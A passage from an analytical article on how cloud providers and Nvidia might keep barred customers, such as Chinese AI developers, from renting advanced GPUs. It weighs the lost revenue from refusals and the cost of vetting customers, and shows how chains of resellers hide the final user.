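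### What a refusal costs the provider

A provider has good reason to stop thieves, because it often bears the loss. It has less financial incentive to refuse a barred customer who pays on time, because it would lose the income.

Faisal gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 after the recent fall. At that price, a customer would pay about $504 million a year to lease 8,000 of them, the size of cluster that Moonshot sought in Europe, though a long contract would probably be cheaper. A provider that refused this customer would lose about $35 million a year if it found another at a price 7% lower, or $252 million if the chips stood idle for six months.

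Even $100,000 spent on lawyers and investigators to check the customer would be only 0.02% of the first year's rent. A provider that fails to discover who is behind a lease of this size probably either did not want to know or was lied to convincingly.

The cost of the check matters more with small customers. Fifteen minutes of staff time at $150 an hour costs $37.50, which is about 5% of the bill for the $770 fine-tuning job and more than the whole bill for someone who rents a chip for an afternoon. No provider will check such customers by hand unless the law requires it.

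A neocloud that accepts $504 million from a Chinese developer could lose access to new chips, and then lose its other customers. For large rentals, this threat gives it a much stronger reason to refuse than its own terms of service do, but also a reason to hide the customer.

### Customers hidden behind resellers

The big providers try to make resellers responsible for what the resellers' customers do. Microsoft applies its acceptable-use policy to anyone who gets access through a customer, and AWS forbids customers to let others misuse its services. Google's standard terms ban reselling, though it authorises some resellers. If a reseller's customer breaks the rules, the provider can suspend the reseller.

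The provider cannot learn from these clauses who the final user is. Shenzhen University bought its AWS time through a Chinese intermediary, so Amazon may have known only the intermediary. A reseller also has an honest commercial reason to keep its customers' names secret, because the provider could offer them a lower price directly.

Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, writes that neoclouds must now give Nvidia a list of their customers and say how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates them any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is accurate, Nvidia asks neoclouds for more information about their customers than US law requires from most cloud providers.

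Such a list can be truthful but uninformative. Megaspeed could have listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, and a reader would have had to look up Apex's owner to find Alibaba. If Apex had then rented the chips to another company, that company would not have appeared on the list. Customers may also change after the chips arrive, so Nvidia would have to ask again from time to time and compare the answers with the neocloud's bills.

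The list could also harm competition, because neoclouds would be giving valuable commercial information to Nvidia, which finances some of their rivals and decides who gets scarce chips. An independent auditor could protect a neocloud's business by checking the names and telling Nvidia only whether the neocloud had kept to the limit. But the auditor would still have to trace each chain of resellers to the final customer, and the resellers in between make their money by not revealing who that is.
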